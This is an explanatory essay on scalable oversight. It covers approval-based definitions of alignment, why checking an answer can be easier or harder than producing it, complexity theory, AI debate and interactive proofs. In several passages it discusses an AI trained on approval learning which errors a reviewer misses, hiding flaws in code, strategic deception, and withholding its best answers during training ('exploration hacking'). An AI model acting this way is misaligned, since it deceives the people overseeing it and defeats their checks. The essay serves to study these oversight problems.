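# Which AI outputs humans can check: producing versus verifying, debate, and alignment defined by approval

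## What does it mean for a human to be able to check an AI's output?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. One of the simplest tests of success is the approval-based definition, which looks only at what a system produces. An output is aligned if and only if a specified judge, under specified conditions, would approve it. The judge is usually a person, or an algorithm standing in for one. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* proposes a version of this idea, in which an agent picks whichever action its human operator would rate best "upon reflection". Common training methods apply a cruder version, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.

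Defining alignment by a judge's approval means nobody has to write down what a good output is, but it makes the result depend entirely on the judge. If the judge cannot tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one, both get the same verdict and count as aligned. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise an AI accurately on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. Much of the theory comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, because complexity theorists have long studied how a weak checker can check the answers of a powerful solver it has no reason to trust.

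### One code change, one reviewer

Programmers who share code submit their edits as a pull request, which a colleague reads and then accepts or sends back. Suppose an AI agent submits a pull request of ten thousand lines and the reviewer approves it. She may have traced every function, or, with eleven more pull requests to review, she may have only read the description and seen that the tests pass. If the definition of alignment requires only that this reviewer approve the change this afternoon, the change is aligned in either case, even if one of its functions returns a wrong value on an input she never considered.

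Some code reviewers do work in a hurry. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more. Developers described a growing volume of pull requests, and submitters who take little care over what their AI tools wrote, which could lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped review. Among those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Approval from such a reviewer may be better evidence that a change has the right aim than that its individual lines are correct. However, these are self-reports from one company, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies that conflict even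 on whether AI-written pull requests are larger than human ones.

Some AI outputs have no recorded human verdict. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. That figure depends heavily on which projects accept AI contributions. In projects with both AI and human authors, 29% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. A missing record also does not prove that nobody looked. But among the AI-written pull requests that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents, so anyone who defines alignment by "the reviewer's approval" has to say whether AI reviewers count.

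### What "can check" may mean

In the most ordinary sense, a person can check an output if she can judge it unaided, with the knowledge and time she has. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed having AIs argue before a human judge, sorts tasks along these lines. The first group is tasks people can do themselves. The second is tasks they can't do but can judge on sight. For example, few people could control a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it lands. The third is tasks where the behaviour is too hard to understand, or the flaw in an answer too subtle, for an unaided person to judge.

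A person may also be able to check an output with help. The AI that wrote the code can explain it, but it chooses what to explain. A rival AI rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to point out what the first AI leaves out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) works through the pull-request case. The rival claims that a function returns an incorrect value on a particular input. The coding AI defends itself by tracing the function step by step. The rival disputes one step, claiming that an outside library called there does not behave as described. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the production system runs a different version. The human can now settle the dispute by looking up one small fact, without understanding the pull request.

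An output may also count as checkable if a person could check it given unlimited time and care. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the drafting of a legal contract as an example. A misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, and what counts as correct is a matter of human judgement. Having experts read a whole contract closely for each training example would be far too expensive. The paper therefore treats "extremely extensive human reflection" as a standard that could be applied in principle, and looks for a cheap procedure that gives the same result.

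The wrong library version shows how far these readings can diverge. The reviewer approves the change when she works alone. She would reject it within a minute with a rival AI's help, and she would also reject it on her own if she had a year. She may also reject a correct change because its method is unfamiliar, then accept it after an explanation. "The judge would approve" therefore has no fixed meaning unless we specify how long the judge has and who is helping.

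### The judge as an algorithm

Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm, H, because it is hard to prove anything about a particular person. H takes a statement and answers yes or no. It judges an output by evaluating a statement that includes it, such as "this code change does what the task asked". The AI can use any amount of computing power, but H must run in polynomial time.

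Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, written n, which is the number of symbols it takes to write the input down. For a number, this is how many digits it has, which for large numbers is far smaller than the number itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that sixty binary digits are enough to write a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds. At a billion steps a second, a method that tries every number up to its input would need at least eighteen years for an input of sixty binary digits.

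An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every fixed power. When n is 100, a computer running a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second but needs about forty trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

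Theorists draw the line of feasibility at polynomial time partly because experience has supported it and partly because it is stable. Switching from one ordinary model of a computer to another doesn't change which problems can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time procedure that calls another polynomial-time procedure also still runs in polynomial time, which helps a judge whose work consists of many small checks. Aaronson grants that there are obvious objections to this line. For example, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

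A person may not be able to check everything that H can. For example, ten thousand lines of code form about 50 million pairs of lines. Checking every pair for a conflict takes polynomial time, because the number of steps grows with the square of the number of lines. At one second a pair, this would take nineteen months of nonstop work, while the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on review.

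Complexity theorists use "problem" to mean an infinite family of questions, and they rate its difficulty by the worst case at each input length. A single pull request has no complexity in this sense. So even if no polynomial-time H can handle a family of questions, the cases that come up in practice may be easy.

H answers yes-or-no problems, whereas people mostly want AI for search problems, where the answer is an object such as a program, a plan or a proof. But a series of yes-or-no questions can often pin the object down. For example, suppose we want the smallest factor of 91 above 1. If 91 has a factor between 1 and itself, the smallest is at most 9, because 10 × 10 is more than 91. We ask whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 9 (yes), from 2 to 5 (no), from 2 to 7 (yes), and from 2 to 6 (no), so the smallest factor is 7. Each question after the first halves the remaining range, so the number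 of questions grows only with the number of digits. Judging a finished output is already a yes-or-no problem, such as whether a piece of code fulfils its task. The question behind the complexity class NP is how much easier this judging is than writing the code. NP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with a short, quickly checkable proof.

H is unrealistic in one respect, because nobody can write down the rule by which a person judges a contract clause. Later papers therefore split the judge into two parts. One is an ordinary algorithm that follows written instructions. The other is a human judgement oracle, a black box that answers a question yes or no in a single step. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the oracle's answers first as fixed and then as random, to allow for the fuzziness of real judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still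 uses an oracle of this kind. Each question to the oracle takes up a real person's time, so the aim is to ask as few as possible.

### Two ways to be wrong

A checking procedure can fail by rejecting something true or by accepting something false, and complexity theorists measure the two separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both measures for a contest between an honest and a dishonest AI. Completeness c means that when the right answer is "yes", the honest AI gets a "yes" from the judge with probability at least c, whatever its opponent does. Soundness s means that when the right answer is "no", the dishonest AI gets a "yes" with probability at most s, whatever it tries. They require c to be above one half and s to be below it. A reviewer who approves every pull request has perfect completeness (c = 1) but the worst possible soundness (s = 1), while one who rejects every pull request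 has c = 0 and s = 0.

The words "whatever it tries" make soundness much stricter than a good track record. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the bugs in her colleagues' code. Her colleagues aren't trying to get bugs past her, but an AI trained to win her approval is rewarded when she misses its bugs, so her 95% rate may not hold for the AI's code.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts reduces error when the errors are independent. If a judge is right two times out of three, the majority of three verdicts is right with probability 20/27, or about 74%, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that the biases of human judges correlate strongly over time and from one judge to the next. Adding reviewers who share a blind spot will therefore repeat the same mistake,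 not correct it.

### What H leaves out

Fatigue also doesn't affect H, so it checks the fortieth pull request of the week the same way as the first. Flattery and jargon change its judgment only if the algorithm is sensitive to them.

Vague questions fit the model badly as well. The theory assumes that every input has one correct answer, but a request for research advice has many acceptable ones. AISI warns that an AI could use this freedom to choose a plausible answer that does harm later. Questions of value are also difficult, because H is mistaken in saying that 91 is prime, but it is much less clear what would make H mistaken in saying that a contract is fair, unless some more careful human judgement sets the standard.

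Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to the more basic idea that an AI's advantage over its judge is mainly computing power. They think the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. An AI that seems to solve a very hard class of problems has probably learned regularities in the cases that arise in the world, and a faster computer would not give the judge that knowledge. This seems a fair criticism of the model, though it does not remove the computational limits. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" from the start.

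### Whether a verdict exists, is correct and is within reach

Even with the judge and the conditions fixed, "the judge would approve" combines three separate questions. One is whether the judge has a verdict at all. If the reviewer would accept the pull request on Monday and reject it on Friday, or if the task was too vague for her to say what would count as success, the definition gives no answer.

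Another question is whether the verdict is correct. Answering it requires a standard independent of the verdict, such as what the code does when it runs, or what the same reviewer would conclude with unlimited time. Someone who holds the simplest approval-based definition can reject the question, because under that definition an output the judge approved is aligned even if it contains a hidden bug. Few people would want to rely on such a definition for software that runs a hospital, and the natural fix is to give the judge better conditions.

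The last question is whether a trained system can produce an output that a human correctly approves. Lechner and colleagues complain that research on scalable oversight has mostly studied how to check that an AI gives the right answers and has largely ignored how to teach it to give them. A winning line of argument may exist that no training process can find. A model may also withhold its best answer during training so that training never reinforces it, which AISI's agenda describes as "exploration hacking". In the pull-request case, the AI might never submit a correct change that the reviewer would approve, even if one exists.

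## When is checking an answer easier than producing it, and when is it harder?

A sudoku can take an evening to solve but only a minute or two to check. Complexity theorists study gaps like this by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, meaning extra information that lets a judge confirm the answer in polynomial time. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", a completed grid is a witness.

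*The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) formally defines NP using a checking relation R(x, y), where x is the question and y is a proposed witness. A problem is in NP if there is a fixed number k and a polynomial-time R such that the answer to x is "yes" exactly when some y of length at most |x|^k makes R(x, y) true, where |x| is the length of x. The witness's length is limited because the judge has to read it. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a judge who can solve the problem alone can ignore the witness.

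A witness that passes the check exists exactly when the right answer is "yes", so the judge has perfect completeness and perfect soundness. An honest AI can supply a passing witness if the right answer is "yes" (c = 1), and nothing a dishonest AI supplies will pass if it is "no" (s = 0). The judge doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it found the witness. However, a witness that is easy to check may be very hard to find.

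### Counting the steps

Suppose a machine has four switches, A, B, C and D, and runs only if their setting obeys four rules:

- A is on, or B is on, or C is on.
- A is off, or B is on, or C is off.
- A is on, or B is off, or D is on.
- A is off, or C is off, or D is off.

This formula is an example from Cook, with switches in place of logical variables. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys all four rules. Suppose an AI proposes turning A and B on and C and D off. The first and third rules hold because A is on, the second because B is on, and the fourth because C is off. Each rule mentions three switches, so checking any proposal takes at most 12 look-ups. Four switches have 16 possible settings, so checking all of them takes at most 192 look-ups.

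The gap grows quickly with the number of switches. With 100 switches and 400 rules, checking a proposal takes at most 1,200 look-ups, but trying all 2¹⁰⁰ settings would take trillions of years. Cook mentions a proven upper limit for cleverer methods of about 1.5ⁿ steps for n switches. At a billion steps a second, that is about thirteen years for 100 switches and five billion billion years for 200. Doubling both the switches and the rules only doubles the work of checking.

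### The gap is a conjecture

Nobody has proved that the search has to take this long. If P equals NP, then a polynomial-time algorithm can find a witness for every "yes" answer in NP, and checking is not much easier than finding. Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP, partly because the switch problem, which they call 3-SAT, is NP-complete. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT problem, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Hundreds of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, are also NP-complete. Cook notes that programmers and engineers have had strong commercial reasons to look for a fast method for any one of them, and decades of work have produced none.

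Cook points out that even a proof that P differs from NP would leave open whether a fast algorithm works on most inputs. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, adds that a machine could outperform people without solving every NP problem if it had better rules of thumb than they do.

A formal proof is the model case of a witness. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a computer can check the proof by comparing symbols, without understanding what it is about. Aaronson explains that no mechanical procedure can tell whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is true. But a procedure can tell whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by listing every possible proof up to that length and checking each one. This takes exponential time, and the P versus NP problem is whether a fast method could replace it.

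Kurt Gödel raised a version of this problem in a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which came to light only around 1989. Urquhart says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Gödel saw that if a machine could search for a proof of length n in only about n or n² steps, it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Mathematicians could set n so high that if the machine found no proof, they would have no reason to think about the problem further.

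A fast search would help only where there is also a fast check. Aaronson says that P versus NP concerns only creativity "whose fruits can quickly be verified by computer programs". If P equalled NP in a practical way, writing a program that composes symphonies as good as Mozart's would reduce to writing a program that recognises them. We might train a neural network to do this using the preferences of hundreds of experts, but we can't determine mathematically how well it would do. Cook makes the same point about designing aeroplane wings and even about mathematics. The shortest formal proof of a theorem may mean nothing to a human reader, and finding a readable proof would require an algorithm that recognises readable proofs.

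### Claims about every case

A pull request is free of bugs only if the code works on every input it could receive. A single input that makes the code fail proves that it has a bug, but there is no equally obvious way to prove that it has none. Suppose the code's behaviour depends on 40 conditions, each true or false. A rival can prove the code wrong by naming one combination that makes it fail, but a reviewer would have to test about 1.1 trillion combinations to confirm by testing alone that the code is right.

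The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. Most theorists expect that NP and coNP are different, but this is unproven, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Cook explains that NP and coNP differ exactly when no formal proof system has short proofs for all the formulas that are always true.

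Some claims that cover every case have short witnesses. For example, "91 has no factor from 2 to 6" rules out five numbers, and its witness is the factorisation 7 × 13. The judge multiplies the two numbers, confirms that both are prime, and sees that both are above 6. The same works for numbers hundreds of digits long, because primality can be tested in polynomial time. Similarly, a programmer may write a function simply enough that a page of reasoning proves it correct. But no known method gives a short witness for every true claim of this kind, and an AI hiding a flaw can write the kind of code that has no short proof.

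The claim that no better answer exists is also a claim about every case. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI for the shortest round trip through 30 towns. The AI can prove that a trip of under 900 kilometres exists by giving one, since anyone can add up the distances. To confirm that no trip is shorter, the company would have to rule out more than 10³⁰ others, either one by one or with an argument that covers many at once. So the company can check an answer to "find a trip of under 900 kilometres" much more easily than an answer to "find the shortest trip", even if the AI returns the same trip for both.

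It is sometimes easy to produce a good output but hard to confirm that it is good. Computers often make random-looking strings by running a short string, called a seed, through a fixed program called a pseudorandom generator. Suppose a lottery company pays a contractor for 200 random bits, and a well-known generator turns each 100-bit seed into 200 bits. A contractor who used a seed could make the string instantly and keep the seed to predict the draws. Anyone who learns the seed can prove the fraud by running the generator again.

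Suppose an honest contractor makes her string by tossing a coin 200 times. At most one 200-bit string in 2¹⁰⁰ comes from a seed, so hers almost certainly does not. But if the generator is good, there is no known short proof that a string has no seed, and trying every seed would again take trillions of years. This also assumes that good generators exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The company could avoid the problem by watching her toss the coin, but it would then be checking how she made the string rather than the string itself.

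### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people conclude too much from P versus NP. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P does not equal NP, that would show only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. It is trivial to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were such an algorithm. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is "yes"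 and stops if the answer is "no". If we give D its own text, it halts exactly when the algorithm's answer is "no", so the algorithm is wrong about D.

If a program halts, a full record of its run is a witness that it does. Cook places the halting problem in a class that resembles NP but doesn't limit the length of the witness or the time to check it. A ten-line program may run longer than the age of the universe before it stops, and a judge who has waited a year can't tell whether it will stop tomorrow.

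Critics of Wentworth's argument reply that the judge doesn't have to rule on every program. One compares the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for another. For example, she could accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and no function calls itself. She would never approve a program that runs forever, though she would reject many that halt. An honest AI could still satisfy her by writing a program of the kind she accepts.

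This seems right when the request leaves the AI a lot of freedom. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026), a survey of formal language theory by an independent researcher, describes the same difference for grammars. Producing some grammatical sentence is trivial because the producer can choose an easy one, whereas someone analysing a sentence has to work with the one they are given. Producing a sentence under tight constraints can be as hard as analysing one, or harder. A customer usually wants a program that does a particular job, such as her accounts, as well as halting. The more she asks for, the less likely it is that a program simple enough for her to approve will do the job.

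Wentworth's main answer is that the danger comes from an AI trying to fool the judge. Such an AI will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, rather than send her one that looks unclear. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

The critics respond that someone else can then point out the trick. A security hole in a large program may be very hard to find, because an attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. Once found, though, it is usually easy to confirm. One critic mentions a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and says that even laypeople can quickly recognise the tricks once someone explains them. Wentworth doubts that a lack of harder examples proves much, since people would mostly fail to notice them. The critic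 suggests looking at cases where the truth comes out anyway, such as when someone who claims to have found a security hole proves it by breaking in.

The critics have the better case on whether a judge can confirm a flaw that someone has shown her. But confirming and fixing a thousand flaws doesn't establish that the code has none left. A rival AI's failure to find any more is good evidence of that only if the rival was able to find such flaws and had a reason to report them.

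### From programs to refrigerators and research

The same disagreement extends well beyond code. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) tries to trace most of his differences with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, to one belief. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. If they are, people can safely delegate most things, including the research needed to align more powerful AIs.

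Wentworth thinks the contents of his house are evidence against the claim that checking is generally easier than producing. If he picked a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually expect to find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he has often had a sore neck at a desk and only later worked out that the screen was at an awkward height. Since buyers don't notice such faults when choosing a product, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AIs to receive work with the same kind of faults, because they won't know what to look for.

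Christiano didn't reply in the comments on the post, so they offer only second-hand evidence about his views. Several commenters said Wentworth had described him wrongly. One pointed out that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is good, which would be odd for someone who thinks checking is generally easy. Another, who said he shares Christiano's view, objected that Wentworth had replaced the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy, which doesn't follow from it. On this view, a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the faults.

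Other commenters defended the products themselves. One said that a person can tell that a bottle is watertight or that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. Another said that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth accepts that a chair's main function is easy to check, but he argues that buyers can outsource only the properties they can check, and that these usually leave out some that matter.

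How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Most people would accept a sore neck to avoid building their own furniture. For powerful AI, Wentworth argues that a single property is enough to block delegation if it is both necessary for survival and hard to check. Two candidates he suggests are strategic deception and whether the system's idea of "human" extends to new situations the way ours does. One commenter replied that deception takes many forms, and that developers who catch the simpler ones learn whether their training tends to produce deceptive AIs and can then change it. But the commenter also thought such checks would probably fail to protect developers who were determined to build a powerful AI regardless.

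Christiano's defender also argued that the case for delegating alignment research doesn't depend on checking being easy. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and need to align AIs four times as smart. If they have failed to align the first group, further research by humans alone is unlikely to help much. If they have succeeded, the first group can help align the second. This argument assumes that AI progress is fairly gradual and that nobody can slow it down. It also leaves people with the difficult task of finding out whether they have aligned the first group.

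An approval-based definition of alignment depends on whether the judge can check the output at all. If a system takes a hundred years to build and ten to check, checking is far easier, but a reviewer with one afternoon still can't do it. The relative difficulty of checking and producing can also change within a single project. One programmer in the discussion finds it hard to judge a colleague's next step halfway through a task, but can review the finished pull request much faster than he could write it. Yet he often can't tell whether the feature was worth building without knowing the plan for the whole project.

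Wentworth also claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP. His example is choosing the best refrigerator by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a test for this or check a purported proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A commenter replied that this is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory. By comparison, we can count how many settings of the four switches obey the rules by trying all 16, and the answer is nine. With 100 switches, this method would take far too long, and no short witness for the count is known. For the refrigerator, nobody can describe even a slow method. If somebody could write a quick formula to score each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, since the buyer could score them all and take the best.

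The commenter's distinction is useful because the two difficulties need different remedies. More computing power or a clever proof can help only a judge who has the facts and knows what would count as a correct answer. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker may never find out whether his own part was to blame.

### How many answers are correct

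Nine of the 16 switch settings are correct, so random guessing takes fewer than two guesses on average. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. If S is the set of possible answers and A is the set of correct ones, random guessing with a perfect checker takes |S|/|A| guesses on average. This means two guesses if half of all answers are correct, however long the answers are, and 2¹⁰⁰ guesses if only one setting of 100 switches is correct.

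When a question has exactly one correct answer, producing it is at least as hard as checking it, because anyone who can produce the answer can check a proposal by comparing the two. When there are many correct answers, this comparison is not enough, because a proposal may differ from the checker's own answer and still be right. Chandak and colleagues compare producing an answer to throwing a dart at a board that represents all the correct answers. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may be hard to define.

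However, checking isn't always hard when a large share of possible answers are correct. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit. Graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, are a harder case. You can easily produce two graphs that don't match under any relabelling of their points by giving one an extra line, but it can be much harder to tell whether two given graphs match. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, but nobody has proved that. Cook lists it among the problems not known to be either in P or NP-complete.

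The share of possible outputs that are correct also affects how likely an approved output is to be correct. Suppose a judge approves every correct output and 1% of the wrong ones, and an AI produces outputs at random until she approves one. If half of the possible outputs are correct, an approved output is correct 99% of the time. If one in a thousand is correct, she approves about ten wrong outputs for every correct one, so an approved output is correct only 9% of the time. If the AI has learned which errors she misses, its approved outputs could be correct much less often.

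### Verifier's law

Training by reinforcement learning works somewhat like this search. The AI makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei therefore expects the ease of checking to determine what AIs learn to do. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that how easily we can train an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

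- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a simple pass or fail.

Wei notes that checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. For example, an answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests saves a reviewer from reading every line of code.

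His main example of success is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One task was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can quickly check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so the system can keep improving its score. But the score doesn't show that the outer hexagon is the smallest possible, because that would require ruling out every arrangement that might fit in a smaller one.

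The "law" is an informal generalisation, and Wei does not measure the proportionality. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so his sample leaves out many of the tasks that could have counted against the law. Wentworth has a similar complaint about NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

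Cryptography shows why a quick check isn't enough to train an AI to solve a task. A computer can test a proposed decryption key almost instantly, but in a good cipher a key with 99 of its 100 bits right produces nonsense, just as a random key does. Training therefore can't use the scores to get closer to the right key. This fits Wei's condition that a check should rank solutions. His prediction also covers only tasks that can be solved.

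Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. She can see whether photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site leaks passwords. If her approval is the training signal, training will improve what she can see but won't directly reward what she can't. It may make security worse if leaving out a security check makes the photos load faster.

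## What can a single untrusted AI prove to a weaker judge?

A witness is a text that the judge reads on her own. If she can also question the AI, and it can't predict her questions, she can check some claims that have no known short witness.

Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to her, and an AI with a camera claims that their colours differ. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the AI can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, so it has a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and a 1/1024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the judge can be almost certain that the colours differ, although she can't see the difference herself.

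*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes the same test for the claim that two graphs don't match under any relabelling of their points. The judge picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which graph she started from. If the graphs don't match, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough AI can work out which. If they do match, the copy could have come from either, so the AI has to guess. For graphs with n points, the judge asks n such questions, and an AI whose claim is false gets them all right with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. The AI must not see the judge's random choices, although a more elaborate protocol removes this requirement.

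### Proofs as conversations

*The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow, 1994) dates interactive proofs to 1985, when László Babai and the team of Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff invented them simultaneously. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai presents the idea as a fable about Merlin, an "infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician", and Arthur, a reasonable but impatient king. Goldwasser's team wanted proofs that convince a judge of a claim without revealing anything else. The test with the balls has this property, since the judge never learns which ball is which colour. The two lines of work shared an award, and ACM SIGACT's citation, *1993 Gödel Prize*, credits them with a new framework for asking what counts as a mathematical proof.

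The class IP contains the yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs. The judge runs in polynomial time and can toss coins, while the AI has unlimited computing power. Some AI must be able to convince her of a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no AI may convince her of a false one with probability above 1/3. The exact thresholds don't matter much, because she can repeat the conversation with fresh coin tosses and take the majority verdict.

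Without the judge's coin flips, the conversation would add nothing, because the AI could work out every question in advance and write down the whole exchange. That text would be an ordinary witness, so the judge could check only claims in NP.

### Checking a sum with one question per variable

Many claims that something holds in every case can be restated as claims about a sum. In the earlier example, the code's behaviour depends on 40 true-or-false conditions. Suppose we can write a formula that equals 1 for each combination that makes the code fail and 0 for each that doesn't. The code is correct exactly when the formula's values for all 1.1 trillion combinations add up to 0. The sum-check protocol lets a judge check such a total without doing the addition.

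For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and add up its values with x and y each set to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The judge and the AI work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100.

Suppose a dishonest AI claims the sum is 5. The judge first asks it to leave x open and add up over y only. The true answer is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 3x = 4x. The judge hasn't worked this out, but she knows the answer must be a straight line in x, because g contains no higher power of x. She also knows the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total. The true line gives 0 + 4 = 4, which would expose the AI's claim as false. So the AI has to send a different line, such as 5x, which gives 0 + 5 = 5.

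The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The AI's line, 5x, gives 35, while the true line, 4x, gives 28. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and this also holds modulo 101 because 101 is prime. These two meet only at x = 0, so the AI gets away with its lie at this stage only if the judge picks 0. Otherwise it has to defend a new false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35.

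Next she asks for g(7, y) as a line in y. The true line is 7 + 14y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 28. The AI needs a sum of 35, so it sends something like 7 + 21y. The judge picks a random y, say 3, where the AI's line gives 70. Both variables now have values, so she computes g(7, 3) herself. She gets 7 + 2 × 7 × 3 = 49, not 70, so she rejects the claim.

Whatever lines the AI sends, it can escape detection only if one of the judge's two random choices lands where a false line meets a true one. The chance is at most 1/101 for each choice, so the AI escapes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. An honest AI that claims 4 sends the true lines and always passes.

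The method saves no work on four terms, but with m variables the sum has 2ᵐ terms and the judge still asks only m questions. If the formula contains powers of a variable up to d, two different answers can agree at up to d points instead of one. The chance that a false claim goes undetected is then at most md/p, where p is the prime, and the judge can make this tiny by choosing a large prime.

For example, she can now check how many settings of 100 switches obey 400 rules, a count for which nobody knows a short witness. The rule "A is on, or B is on, or C is on" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C), which equals 1 if the setting obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying all 400 expressions together gives a formula whose sum over all settings is the count. The prime must be larger than 2¹⁰⁰, since otherwise two different counts could leave the same remainder. The rules mention a switch 1,200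 times, which limits the AI's chance of getting a wrong count past her to 1,200/2¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10²⁷.

### Shamir's theorem

In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser conjectured that some problems in coNP, the class of claims that something holds in every case, have no interactive proofs. In 1989 Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used the algebra behind sum-check to prove that every problem in coNP has one. The IEEE Computer Society describes the result as a surprise, because earlier evidence had pointed the other way.

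Adi Shamir then extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose two players take turns on a board with n squares, and every game ends within n moves. A computer can determine whether the first player can force a win by trying every line of play, erasing each one before starting the next. This needs little memory but may take exponential time. A winning strategy is not a short witness, because it must contain a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent. Shamir's theorem implies that an AI can still prove to the judge, through a conversation, that the first player can force a win.

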